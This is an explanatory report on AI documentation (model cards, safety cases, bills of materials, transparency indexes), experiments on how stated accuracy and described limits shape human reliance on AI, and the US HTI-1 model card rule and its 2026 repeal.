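Developers write many test reports themselves, mainly for assessors. Like model cards, these reports can leave out unwelcome details, and a developer that runs ten tests can publish only the best result. An outside tester has less reason to report selectively, provided the developer cannot block publication.

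A safety case combines such records into an argument for one particular use. Its main claim might be that the pneumonia model is safe enough to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, provided a radiologist reads every image within four hours. The author divides that claim into smaller ones: that the model detects enough pneumonia cases among this hospital's patients, that nobody has replaced the approved file, and that radiologists meet the four-hour limit. A local test could support the claim about detection, a signature check the claim about the file, and the hospital's reading times the claim about radiologists. According to Oke, records from a running system can support a safety argument built with AMLAS, a method for making such arguments about machine learning, but do not amount to one on their own.

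The organisation responsible for the system normally prepares the safety case for a regulator or an independent assessor. The format suits safety-critical work because the author has to argue that the system is fit for a specific setting. But an author who has already decided that the system is safe can collect only the evidence that supports that conclusion, as happened with the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft.

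### Which records provide the strongest evidence

The records fall into three levels according to how much a reader has to take on trust.

| Evidence | Records | What the reader must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own claim | Unsigned model cards, datasheets, FactSheets, system cards, Model Facts labels and bills of materials; the developer's own test reports | That the claim is true and nobody has altered it |
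| A claim protected against tampering | Signed versions of these documents; signed model files | That the claim is true |
| An independent result | An outside laboratory's test report; a hospital's test on its own patients | That the testers did the work well and the conditions match the intended use |

A safety case has no fixed place in the table, because a crucial step that depends on the developer's word weakens the whole argument.

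A vendor that signs a document cannot quietly revise its accuracy figures after an accident or plausibly deny having published them. The signature does not show that the figures are true, but it may make vendors more careful, particularly if a contract or regulator refers to the signed version.

Some newer tools make it less necessary to trust the developer, even without an outside tester. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which creates a signed bill of materials while a model is training and records its datasets, computing environment and hashes. Other systems use secure hardware to provide evidence of similar facts. Such records are better evidence than a list someone writes from memory months later, because a developer would find it harder to name a dataset it had not used. They still would not show that the dataset suited the hospital's patients.

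Independent testing can overturn a developer's claims. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which was in use at more than half of US hospitals. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance model providers claim and the performance independent users obtain.

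An assessor should ask both who produced a result and how closely the test matched the intended use. An outside laboratory could run a flawless test of the pneumonia model on patients unlike the hospital's, and an honest test by the vendor on the hospital's own X-rays would then be a better guide.

### How complete the records are

In October 2022, about 43% of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, searched these 32,111 cards for standard sections. They found training sections in 74.3% of the cards, limitations in 17.4% and evaluation in 15.4%. Their software detected results in 26.9% of the cards with an evaluation section, or about 4% of all cards. The software probably missed some results, but those it found tended to be averages over a whole test set, which can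 hide failures in particular groups. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models included these sections more often, with limitations in 39% and evaluation in 47%.

More recent studies suggest that little has changed for the typical model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of Hugging Face models have no card and fewer than 15% report accuracy. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found no evaluation information for about 74% of the models it examined. It also measured the models' performance directly and concluded that documentation alone is not a reliable guide to how well a model performs.

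Erfan and colleagues provide the largest recent figures. They used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. A licence appeared in 73% of the bills, datasets in 39%, limitations in 17% and a safety risk assessment in 10%. The share with limitations is almost the same as Liang and colleagues found in 2022, although the studies used different samples and methods.

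The average completeness score, 54 out of 100, makes these records look more complete than they are. Every record received full marks for required fields such as a serial number and version, which the tool can supply itself, and the lowest score in the study was 46.6. Almost every model had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. The tool may have caused some of the gaps. No record had an entry for how autonomously the model operates, which suggests that the tool had no source for that information.

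Popular models still have better documentation. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), a keyword search found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models. This measure is generous, since one short passage on intended use would count.

The best-known measure of transparency among the companies behind the largest models is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores them on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Much of the fall could reflect a harder test, because only 9 indicators stayed the same and the researchers made others stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy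 use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when approached also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

The Index found that companies usually published test results but often left out what an outsider would need to check them. Many gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being able to do the task, so a buyer cannot tell how much of a high score reflects ability.

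Completeness scores also depend heavily on what researchers count. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%, while it scored 14 points in the Index. They used language models to judge whether public documents covered a list of topics, and gave 45% of the marks to safety evaluation and critical risks. The Index also covers data sources, computing resources and how people use the model, and it requires code and prompts for an evaluation to count as reproducible. The two projects also assessed partly different xAI models. A company can evidently discuss most safety topics in its documents and still disclose little that an outsider could verify.

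Assessors may see more than these public documents contain. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that model providers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments favour this. Private disclosure might improve a regulator's decision, but it gives hospitals and operators no new information.

The same limit applies to medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence behind each device it authorises, and this is often the closest thing to a test report that a hospital can read. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 AI devices authorised up to July 2023.

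| Item | Share of summaries that included it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 28.2% |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases found) | 24.0% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients correctly cleared) | 22.0% |
| Number of test sites | 18.4% |
| Assessment of bias between groups | 8.7% |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 4.5% |

The pneumonia hospital would have had little chance of spotting its problem from a typical summary, since more than 95% of summaries did not describe the patients' demographics. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300, small enough to produce the wide margin of error in the earlier example. Summaries from 2021 onwards were more likely to include an assessment of bias (19.3%, up from 2.5%) but less likely to include safety results (13.4%, down from 36.8%). *Machine Learning-Enabled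 Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that, of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, fewer than a fifth had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% had data on race or ethnicity.

Missing information does not prove that nobody did the test, because manufacturers may have given the FDA results that never reached the summary. Most of these devices also came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, without being required to run a new clinical trial.

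Evidence that patients benefit is even scarcer. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that directly mattered to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34, so few would count as fully independent. The true number of trials is probably higher, because the researchers relied on links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any trial that a hospital or university ran later without the manufacturer.

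## Does advance information about a system change how far people follow it?

Few researchers have tested a complete model card on its intended readers. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether such information was useful, or to whom. Most experiments have tested one part of a card at a time, such as an accuracy figure, a note about the training data or a list of limits, and these parts have quite different effects. A high accuracy figure tends to make people follow a system more often overall, though its influence shrinks once they see results. A description of the situations in which a system fails can make people more careful in those situations. This is much closer to appropriate reliance, but people tend to forget failures they never encounter.

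### Adding cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a field experiment on whole model cards. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee on their team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team posted 26 cards in one week and 16 the next, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

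Downloads can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a model's card, such as a holiday or growing interest in AI. Liang and colleagues therefore chose 92 similar models as controls, left their cards unchanged and made a difference-in-differences comparison. This method subtracts the change in downloads among the controls from the change among the models with new cards. If downloads rose by 5% among the controls and by 20% among the models with new cards, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the new cards. That assumption is plausible because the controls had similar ages, downloads and documentation. Assigning the new cards at random would have made the assumption safer, but Liang and colleagues describe random selection only for the controls.

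| | First batch (26 models) | Second batch (16 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Change with new cards | +2.2% | +29.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.5% to +5.9% | +10.6% to +47.5% |
| Change among controls | +2.4% | No significant change |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant in the second batch but almost exactly zero in the first, larger batch. The small number of models is a more likely reason for this disagreement than the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Their explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of the uploads in both batches, and a holiday slump should have affected the controls too. Cards may well increase downloads, but this experiment can't establish by how much.

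Even a clear increase in downloads would not show that people relied more on the model's outputs. A download means only that a person or an automated script fetched the model's files. A developer may then delete the model after an afternoon of testing or build it into a product with thousands of users. Downloads are therefore a rough measure of adoption, the kind of decision an assessor makes, and don't measure whether an operator followed a particular output. Nor are more downloads always better, because if a model card truthfully warned that a model performed badly on older patients, hospitals with many older patients ought to download it less.

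### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Accuracy is the kind of advance information that researchers have tested most thoroughly. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people recruited online to predict whether a speed dater would want to see their date again. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own.

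The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some received no accuracy figure. The researchers told the others that the model had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in an earlier test, and repeated the figure with every prediction. These figures were all true, because the researchers had built four models with those test scores that made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment. Any difference in behaviour between the groups therefore came from the stated figure.

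During the first 20 dates, participants who initially disagreed with the model switched to its answer more often if the stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. A figure of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as no figure. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

Participants then saw their own score and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. Over the next 20 dates, stated accuracy had a much smaller effect on switching. The effect was still statistically significant, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation.

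Two further experiments varied what people observed. In one, with 757 participants, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 dates. After a perfect score, people still switched more often if the stated accuracy was 90% than if it was 60%, but after a score of 55% the researchers detected no difference. In the other, with 1,042 participants, the model's observed score strongly affected switching whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. The stated accuracy also had an effect, even after a score of 55%, probably because the gap between the two stated figures was wider than in the first experiment. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that a model's accuracy influenced trust more than how faithfully its explanations reflected its workings.

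Experience can correct a misleading figure only if people find out how often the system is right. Yin and colleagues gave participants a score after 20 cases, but a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, and may never hear about a tumour that both the radiologist and the model missed. A figure from a model card could therefore keep influencing radiologists for much longer.

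Yin and colleagues also measured how often people adopted the model's answers, whether right or wrong, so the extra switching was not necessarily appropriate.

In the deception-detection experiments of *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people relied more on a machine's predictions when they saw an accuracy figure, even if the figure was 50%, which is no better than chance on a two-way question. Participants apparently took the number itself as a recommendation. The effect of the 50% figure almost disappeared when the researchers also explained it as a frequency. The result may depend on details of presentation, because *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. Still, together with the speed-dating results, the 2018 finding suggests that assessors shouldn't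 count on a poor score to make operators cautious.

### Why understanding the figure may not help

These results may arise because people do not fully understand percentages. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested this with 281 people who judged loan applications with advice from an AI system that was 75% accurate. They compared participants who received no accuracy figure with others who received one, either alone or with an analogy from a more familiar subject. In a second experiment, they gave 248 people analogies from several subjects, in case some participants had disliked or distrusted the first one.

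The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, and successful ones slightly raised trust in the system. They did not improve reliance or the quality of decisions, even for participants who were poor with numbers. He and colleagues suspect that people followed the system too little because they overestimated their own ability to judge loans.

That explanation makes sense, because a system's accuracy is useful mainly in comparison with one's own. Someone who is right 60% of the time but believes the figure is 85% can understand that a system is right 75% of the time and still see no reason to defer to it. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they explored why people changed their behaviour after seeing the scores. Participants seemed to follow the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen well short of its stated accuracy. The score screen showed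 participants both their own accuracy and the model's, whereas a model card gives only the model's.

### Facts about data and developers

Researchers have also tested how people respond to the kinds of facts that provenance records contain. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a sample of the training images for a system that supposedly recognised facial expressions. Some participants saw happy and sad faces that were all labelled correctly, while the rest saw faces with half the labels wrong. Some participants then saw the system classify four faces. In one version it was right every time, and in another it was right about both white faces and wrong about both Black ones.

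Participants who saw accurate labels rated the training data about three points higher on a seven-point credibility scale, and those who found the data credible tended to trust the system more. Among participants who saw biased results, finding the data credible was no longer linked to believing the system was competent, but it was linked to greater willingness to take the system's advice. Favorable information about the training data may therefore have weakened the effect of direct evidence that the system was failing.

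This finding concerns attitudes only. Chen and Sundar call willingness to take advice "behavioral trust", but they measured it with three questionnaire items, and nobody had to make a decision with the system's help. The contrast in the training data was also much starker than most datasheet readers would encounter.

*User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring behaviour. Forty-two students did a practice job interview and later rated how concise and how anxious their answers had been. They then read a description of an AI model, passed a quiz on it and rated their answers again alongside the model's scores. Half read that a graduate student had built a basic model from 150 interview transcripts. The others read that Meta had built an advanced neural network, trained it on 63 million news articles and refined it on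 more than 100 interview transcripts. There was no model, and trained human raters produced the scores in the same way for both groups.

Students who read the advanced description moved their own ratings significantly further towards the system's scores than the other group did. They also agreed more with its written feedback and were more willing to apply it in future interviews. Their trust ratings were slightly higher, but not significantly so, and a researcher who had used only the trust questionnaire might have concluded that the description made little difference. With 21 students in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on trust.

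Neither description gave evidence of how well either model judged interviews. The advanced model's main advantages were a famous developer, a more complex algorithm and a vast collection of news articles, and its description also labelled its complexity "Advanced". The experiment changed all these details together, so it cannot show which ones impressed the students. But it shows that accurate provenance facts of this kind could make people defer to a system for poor reasons.

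People may also overlook the provenance facts that matter most. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between pairs of models that predicted whether offenders would reoffend. Participants generally gave most weight to the size of the training dataset, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the training data was relevant, which was the crucial question for the hospital with the pneumonia model.

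### Choosing which system to use

Accuracy labels look more useful when people have several systems to choose from. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, gave 330 people 30 decisions each about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

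Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw a test accuracy of roughly 65% or 90% for each system. Test accuracy was an imperfect guide, because a third of the bad systems also had a high one. These systems represented models that do well in tests but fail in use because of flaws in their training data.

| Bad systems among the ten | Change in share of decisions handed to AI | Fall in the odds of choosing a bad system | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
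|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Not significant | About 91% | 1.2 |
| Six | Not significant | About 60% | 0.8 |
| Nine | Not significant | About 55% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Accuracy labels hardly changed how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems. This benefit shrank as bad systems became more common. When nine systems were bad, three of the four with high test accuracy were bad, so even someone who read the labels carefully would usually have chosen a bad one.

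A further 30 participants faced nine bad systems but also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could always identify the good one. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people with no information. They handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, even though the good system was right 90% of the time and earlier studies suggested that people would be right about 55% of the time alone. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always used the good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons why participants didn't hand over more decisions.

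Documentation helped participants considerably in choosing a system, a task that resembled an assessor's. It helped much less in choosing whether to use that system or answer alone, which was closer to an operator's decision. The size of the benefit probably wouldn't carry over to a hospital, because a system that gets 85% of yes-or-no questions wrong is far worse than guessing, and real products on a shortlist are likely to be much closer in quality. Participants also handed over decisions before seeing the AI's answers, so the experiment could not test whether they would have caught its mistakes.

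### Descriptions of what a system cannot do

Driving experiments provide better evidence about mistakes, because researchers can watch what people do when a system reaches its limits. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied a system that keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

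Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, gives the results of an experiment in which 51 people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks. All used the same system, but 17 read a correct description of it, 17 read one that left out its problems, and 17 read one that added problems that never occurred. Throughout each drive, participants could work on a visual task unrelated to driving. Drivers who expected trouble should have spent less time on this task, so the researchers used the rate at which people completed it to measure their alertness.

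| Description | Trust and acceptance over three drives | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers did less of the side task when a known limit was likely to matter |
| Problems left out | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers did less of the side task only after they had met the problem once |
| False problems added | Started lower, then rose steadily | Drivers were already less wary of the false problems on the second drive |

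Drivers with the correct description adjusted their attention to the situation rather than becoming more cautious or more relaxed throughout the drive. A list of limits ought to produce this behaviour, but none of the accuracy experiments shows it.

The results also give vendors who want to keep their customers some reason to disclose faults, at least if customers will eventually discover them. Trust rose among drivers who read the correct description, even though they met the same failures as drivers whose description left out the problems. Trust fell when a failure came as a surprise. Omitting the problems produced higher trust only at the beginning, and adding false ones reduced it only temporarily.

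With experience, all three groups came to understand the system in much the same way as the correctly informed drivers. In a second study for the thesis, 15 people read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving. They tended to forget limits they had read about but not encountered, so the thesis recommends reminding drivers of such limits periodically.

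This fading is a serious problem for safety documents because the failures most worth documenting are often dangerous ones that operators rarely see in ordinary use. An operator could read an excellent card, see nothing go wrong for six months, and no longer be watching for the listed failure when it happens.

An introduction can also change behaviour by altering a driver's general confidence in the car. In another simulator experiment, 40 people rode along a motorway for 17 minutes in a car that drove itself but sometimes needed them to take over. Some had received an introduction designed to raise their trust, and the others one designed to lower it. Drivers in the first group looked at the road less and at a side task more, and they reacted more slowly when they had to take over to avoid an obstacle. Six of them hit it, while everyone in the second group avoided it. Lowering drivers' trust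 is not a general solution, because the second group also took over more often when there was no need.

Trust may matter less than understanding once a system has failed. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that drivers' understanding of the system influenced how they reacted to its failure, but their trust in it did not. This finding is compatible with the earlier one, because an introduction that praises or criticises a system can change both what drivers believe it can do and how closely they watch it. Readers of a document about a system therefore need to know what a failure looks like and what to do about it, which a general appeal for caution doesn't tell them.

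### How far the results apply to professionals

The driving results probably apply well to ordinary drivers, who are the real users of such systems. Their relevance to pilots and clinicians, who are formally trained and work in teams, is less clear. The other experiments mostly used online workers or students with no special skill at the task and little at stake. Yin and colleagues warn that higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decision, could change their results. They tested the effect of stakes only in a very limited way, by offering a ten-cent bonus.

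Expertise could make advance information more useful. Professionals may have a better idea of their own accuracy, which would help them make the comparison that many lay participants could not make. They may also take a statement about testing more seriously, as the West Point cadets did in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment. But Küper and colleagues' study of dermatologists showed that expertise does not guarantee better reliance.

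Professionals also use a system for months or years, while most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. With reliable feedback, professionals should gradually come to rely on their own experience instead of the figure on the card, but if feedback is slow or missing, they may keep depending on that figure and forget the rare failures listed below it.

The experimenters also made sure that people saw the information, whereas a busy clinician may never open a model card. Chu and colleagues made students repeat a quiz until they had answered every question correctly, and Yin and colleagues displayed the stated accuracy beside each prediction.

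## Did hospitals and clinicians use AI model cards when US rules required them?

From January 2025, US federal rules required the health record software that most hospitals use to offer a model card for each predictive tool it supplied, but didn't require anyone to read the cards. In October 2026 the government decided to end the requirement, partly because it had concluded that clinicians rarely read them. Critics replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose and supervise the tools. Most of the evidence in this dispute is about what people said they wanted or had time for, which is a poor guide to whether they opened a card.

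### A rule written with buyers in mind

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Software companies take part voluntarily, but hospitals need certified products for some Medicare programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

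ONC finalised HTI-1 (Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability), the rule that introduced the cards, in December 2023. ONC (2024) corrected the effective date to 11 March 2024, and developers had until the end of that year to update their products. From then on, if certified software came with a tool that predicted, for example, sepsis or a patient's return to hospital, it had to show users 31 source attributes for that tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises these attributes, which covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks and limits, training data, validation and performance, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. The software also had to let users change the entries, so a hospital could in principle add results from its own patients. Separately, developers had to manage the risks of the tools they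 supplied.

ONC's economic case for HTI-1 depended mainly on assessors. ONC expected hospitals with better information to choose and use more accurate tools. For sepsis alone, it estimated that hospitals' move to models that detected more cases would save up to $3 billion over ten years.

### The agency's case for repeal

HTI-5, the proposal to remove the cards and end the risk-management duties, appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025, when the card requirement was almost a year old. The reasons were partly political. HTI-1 had cited two Biden executive orders that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and a new order directed agencies to revise actions that conflicted with US dominance in AI. ONC conceded that it had first proposed the cards more than six months before the main Biden order on AI, but said that many of its assumptions matched that order's aims.

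ONC also gave practical reasons. Developers had told it that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use source attributes during care. ONC had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, or that the cards had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test a tool on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong in HTI-1 to assume that hospitals and clinicians would find the information valuable when deciding whether to adopt or use a tool, and that the forecast savings were not appearing.

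The claim about clinicians' time came from an April 2025 letter from the software developers' trade association, sent less than four months after the requirement began. The claim calls for caution because the developers wanted the requirement removed. But they also run the software that displays the cards, so they may know better than anyone else how often people open them. The proposal cites their opinion but no counts of how often the cards were opened.

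ONC did cite counts to show that clinicians used another feature, which reconciles medication lists. It quoted reports that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications and that clinicians using Oracle Health had rejected 2.69 million outside medications a month. Those reports covered 2024, before the cards were compulsory, so they could not have shown whether hospitals and clinicians used the cards once they were required. They do show that vendors can measure this kind of activity and that ONC knew where to find the results.

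The lack of public evidence only weakly suggests that nobody used the cards, because hospitals have little reason to publish what their purchasing committees read, and software companies have little reason to publish access logs. Even if half of all hospitals had consulted the cards in 2025, a regulator searching public sources that December might have found nothing. Evidence of better care would take longer to appear, because a hospital that had bought its sepsis model before 2025 might not choose another for years.

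ONC's complaint about uneven coverage is stronger. The requirement applied to developers of certified record software but not to the many other companies that sell similar AI tools to hospitals, which the trade association called "simply unacceptable". A hospital comparing its record vendor's sepsis alert with a start-up's could count on a model card only for the vendor's. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, accuracy labels helped people choose partly because all ten systems had one. Uneven coverage is as much a reason to widen the rule as to repeal it, but ONC said its limited legal authority kept it from treating similar technologies alike.

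Developers also said that the requirements were expensive and held back innovation. Some of the cost they described was unrelated to the cards. HTI-1 required developers to support predictive tools that used any item in a national list of health data, including unlikely inputs such as the type of a patient's phone number. The proposal would have separately shortened that list, and ONC expected this change alone to reduce the burden significantly.

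### Committees may read what clinicians do not

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health information, opposed removing the model card requirement in its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026). It said that transparency was generally meant to support evaluation by a health system's AI governance process, not decisions by individual clinicians at the point of care. AMIA said that health systems request and review model cards when they consider adopting AI, and can use them to train and guide staff, but it conceded that physicians may not always look at the information. ONC and AMIA therefore disagree mainly about whether the cards help health systems assess AI, rather than whether clinicians use them at the point of care. On that main question, ONC had only a lack of evidence to point to, and AMIA gave no figures for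 how many health systems review the cards or how often a card changes a decision.

Second, AMIA argued that less than a year of experience was too little to judge the requirement. It asked ONC what literature review or evaluation had produced the finding of no evidence, and whether anyone had monitored the requirement at all. It added that developers had already paid to build the system, so repeal could save only the cost of maintaining it. These are good reasons to wait and measure, but they are not evidence that the cards worked, and AMIA itself said there was too little data to determine how effective the cards were.

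AMIA said its physician members had repeatedly told it that they would not trust an AI tool unless they at least had the opportunity to assess how its developers had trained it. According to AMIA, they might seldom take that opportunity, but they would be more likely to distrust advice from a tool whose information was withheld. If AMIA is right, a model card can reassure physicians who never open it.

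That reassurance is justified only if somebody, such as a hospital committee, has read the card and tested the tool. The members were also predicting their own reactions, and a physician who has never opened a card might not notice if it were removed.

AMIA cited a survey by the American Medical Association in which 78% of physicians rated information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored as useful, and 72% said the same of validation data. The survey compared attitudes in 2023 and 2024, before developers had to provide the cards. It measured whether physicians liked the idea of such information, not whether they would take the time to read 31 entries between patients.

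### What California learned from its hospitals

California's Attorney General also objected, and had evidence from an inquiry begun in August 2022 into how hospitals handle racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), many of the hospitals it questioned said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and reported that important information was proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

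These answers do not quite contradict ONC's claim that providers do not engage with the information, although the letter presents them as doing so. The inquiry opened more than two years before the cards became compulsory, and the letter does not date the hospitals' answers. If the answers came before 2025, they show that hospitals lacked information the cards might have supplied, but not whether hospitals read the cards once they had them. If some came later, they may suggest that the cards were not reaching the people who answered, or that the tools came from companies outside the rule.

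A card would also have solved only part of the problem, since the vendor writes it. But it gives the hospital specific claims to question instead of a general assurance. California gives the example of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm treated high past costs as a sign of medical need. It underestimated how ill Black patients were, because they had less access to care and therefore tended to cost less. A card that plainly stated what the algorithm predicted could have alerted an assessor, but only one who understood why cost was a poor substitute for need.

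Another of California's examples was harder to detect from documentation. The University of California San Francisco found that a model for predicting missed appointments led to more double-booking of poor and marginalised patients. Even a developer that described the model honestly might not have foreseen that a clinic's booking policy, combined with the model's predictions, would lead to longer waits. To find the problem, the hospital would have had to check which patients were being double-booked.

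The letter also relies on the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a partnership of health systems, technology companies and others that promotes a voluntary model card. In March 2025 CHAI collected more than 150 responses from its members, and about 90% of respondents rated transparency in AI as important. Their organisations had joined a coalition for responsible AI, and they included technology firms and academics as well as health systems, so the result is weak evidence about the typical hospital.

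California's letter provides more relevant evidence. It reports that CHAI deployed its card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, which shows that large health systems were willing to try a card that no regulation required. The timing is uncertain, because the letter places the deployment later in 2025 but cites a CHAI post dated 3 March of that year. Deployment also means only that the cards were available. The letter doesn't state how many people read them, or how many tools health systems rejected, restricted or tested as a result.

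California argued that if providers found the cards difficult, ONC should improve them instead of abolishing them. This is sensible if the problem was layout or jargon, but less persuasive if clinicians lack the time to read even a well-designed card while seeing patients. California also argued, citing court rulings, that an executive order does not excuse an agency from justifying its decision.

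### What a count of openings would and would not settle

Access logs would be the most direct evidence of use, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a hospital has 20 predictive tools that produce 100,000 alerts a year, and its AI committee opens each tool's model card before purchase, before launch and at an annual review. The log would show 60 openings, or about one for every 1,700 alerts. A regulator looking for use at the bedside would see almost none, although the committee had checked every tool. The log would have to record each reader's role and the date to distinguish a committee's review before purchase from a clinician's use during a shift.

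A high number of card openings could also be misleading, because staff might have clicked a link by accident or completed a compulsory training exercise. To find out whether cards improved decisions, a researcher would need to know what hospitals did next. ONC's proposal named two suitable outcomes, the removal of deficient algorithms and local testing of deployed ones. Because some hospitals would test their tools anyway, the researcher would need to compare how often these outcomes occurred in hospitals with and without cards.

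California could use its inquiry as a rough baseline and ask the same hospitals the same questions again to see whether fewer of them depend on vendors' assurances. The health systems that tried CHAI's card could report how many tools they reviewed with it and how often they changed their minds. Neither would prove that the card caused a change, because hospitals were also learning more about AI during that time, but both would give more direct evidence of use than another survey about whether transparency matters.

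Records of decisions can include information that no model card contains. *Nonalgorithmic* describes documents from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These figures show how much human review changed the outcome, but not who was right. A hospital that kept similar records of overridden alerts would learn about its clinicians' reliance on AI, whether or not those clinicians read the documentation.

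### The final rule

ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents it as a way to reduce the burden on developers, increase competition and refocus certification on data exchange between systems. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditor, the GAO, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, with a few provisions following on 1 January 2027. The source attributes and risk-management duties both end on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic, so the cards will have been compulsory for almost exactly two years.

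Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC removed the requirements for three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care. The first reason goes further than the proposal, which said only that there was no public evidence of use. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, similarly reports that ONC found little use of the cards in high-pressure work and no benefits that justified the cost. Neither account mentions a measurement behind the change.

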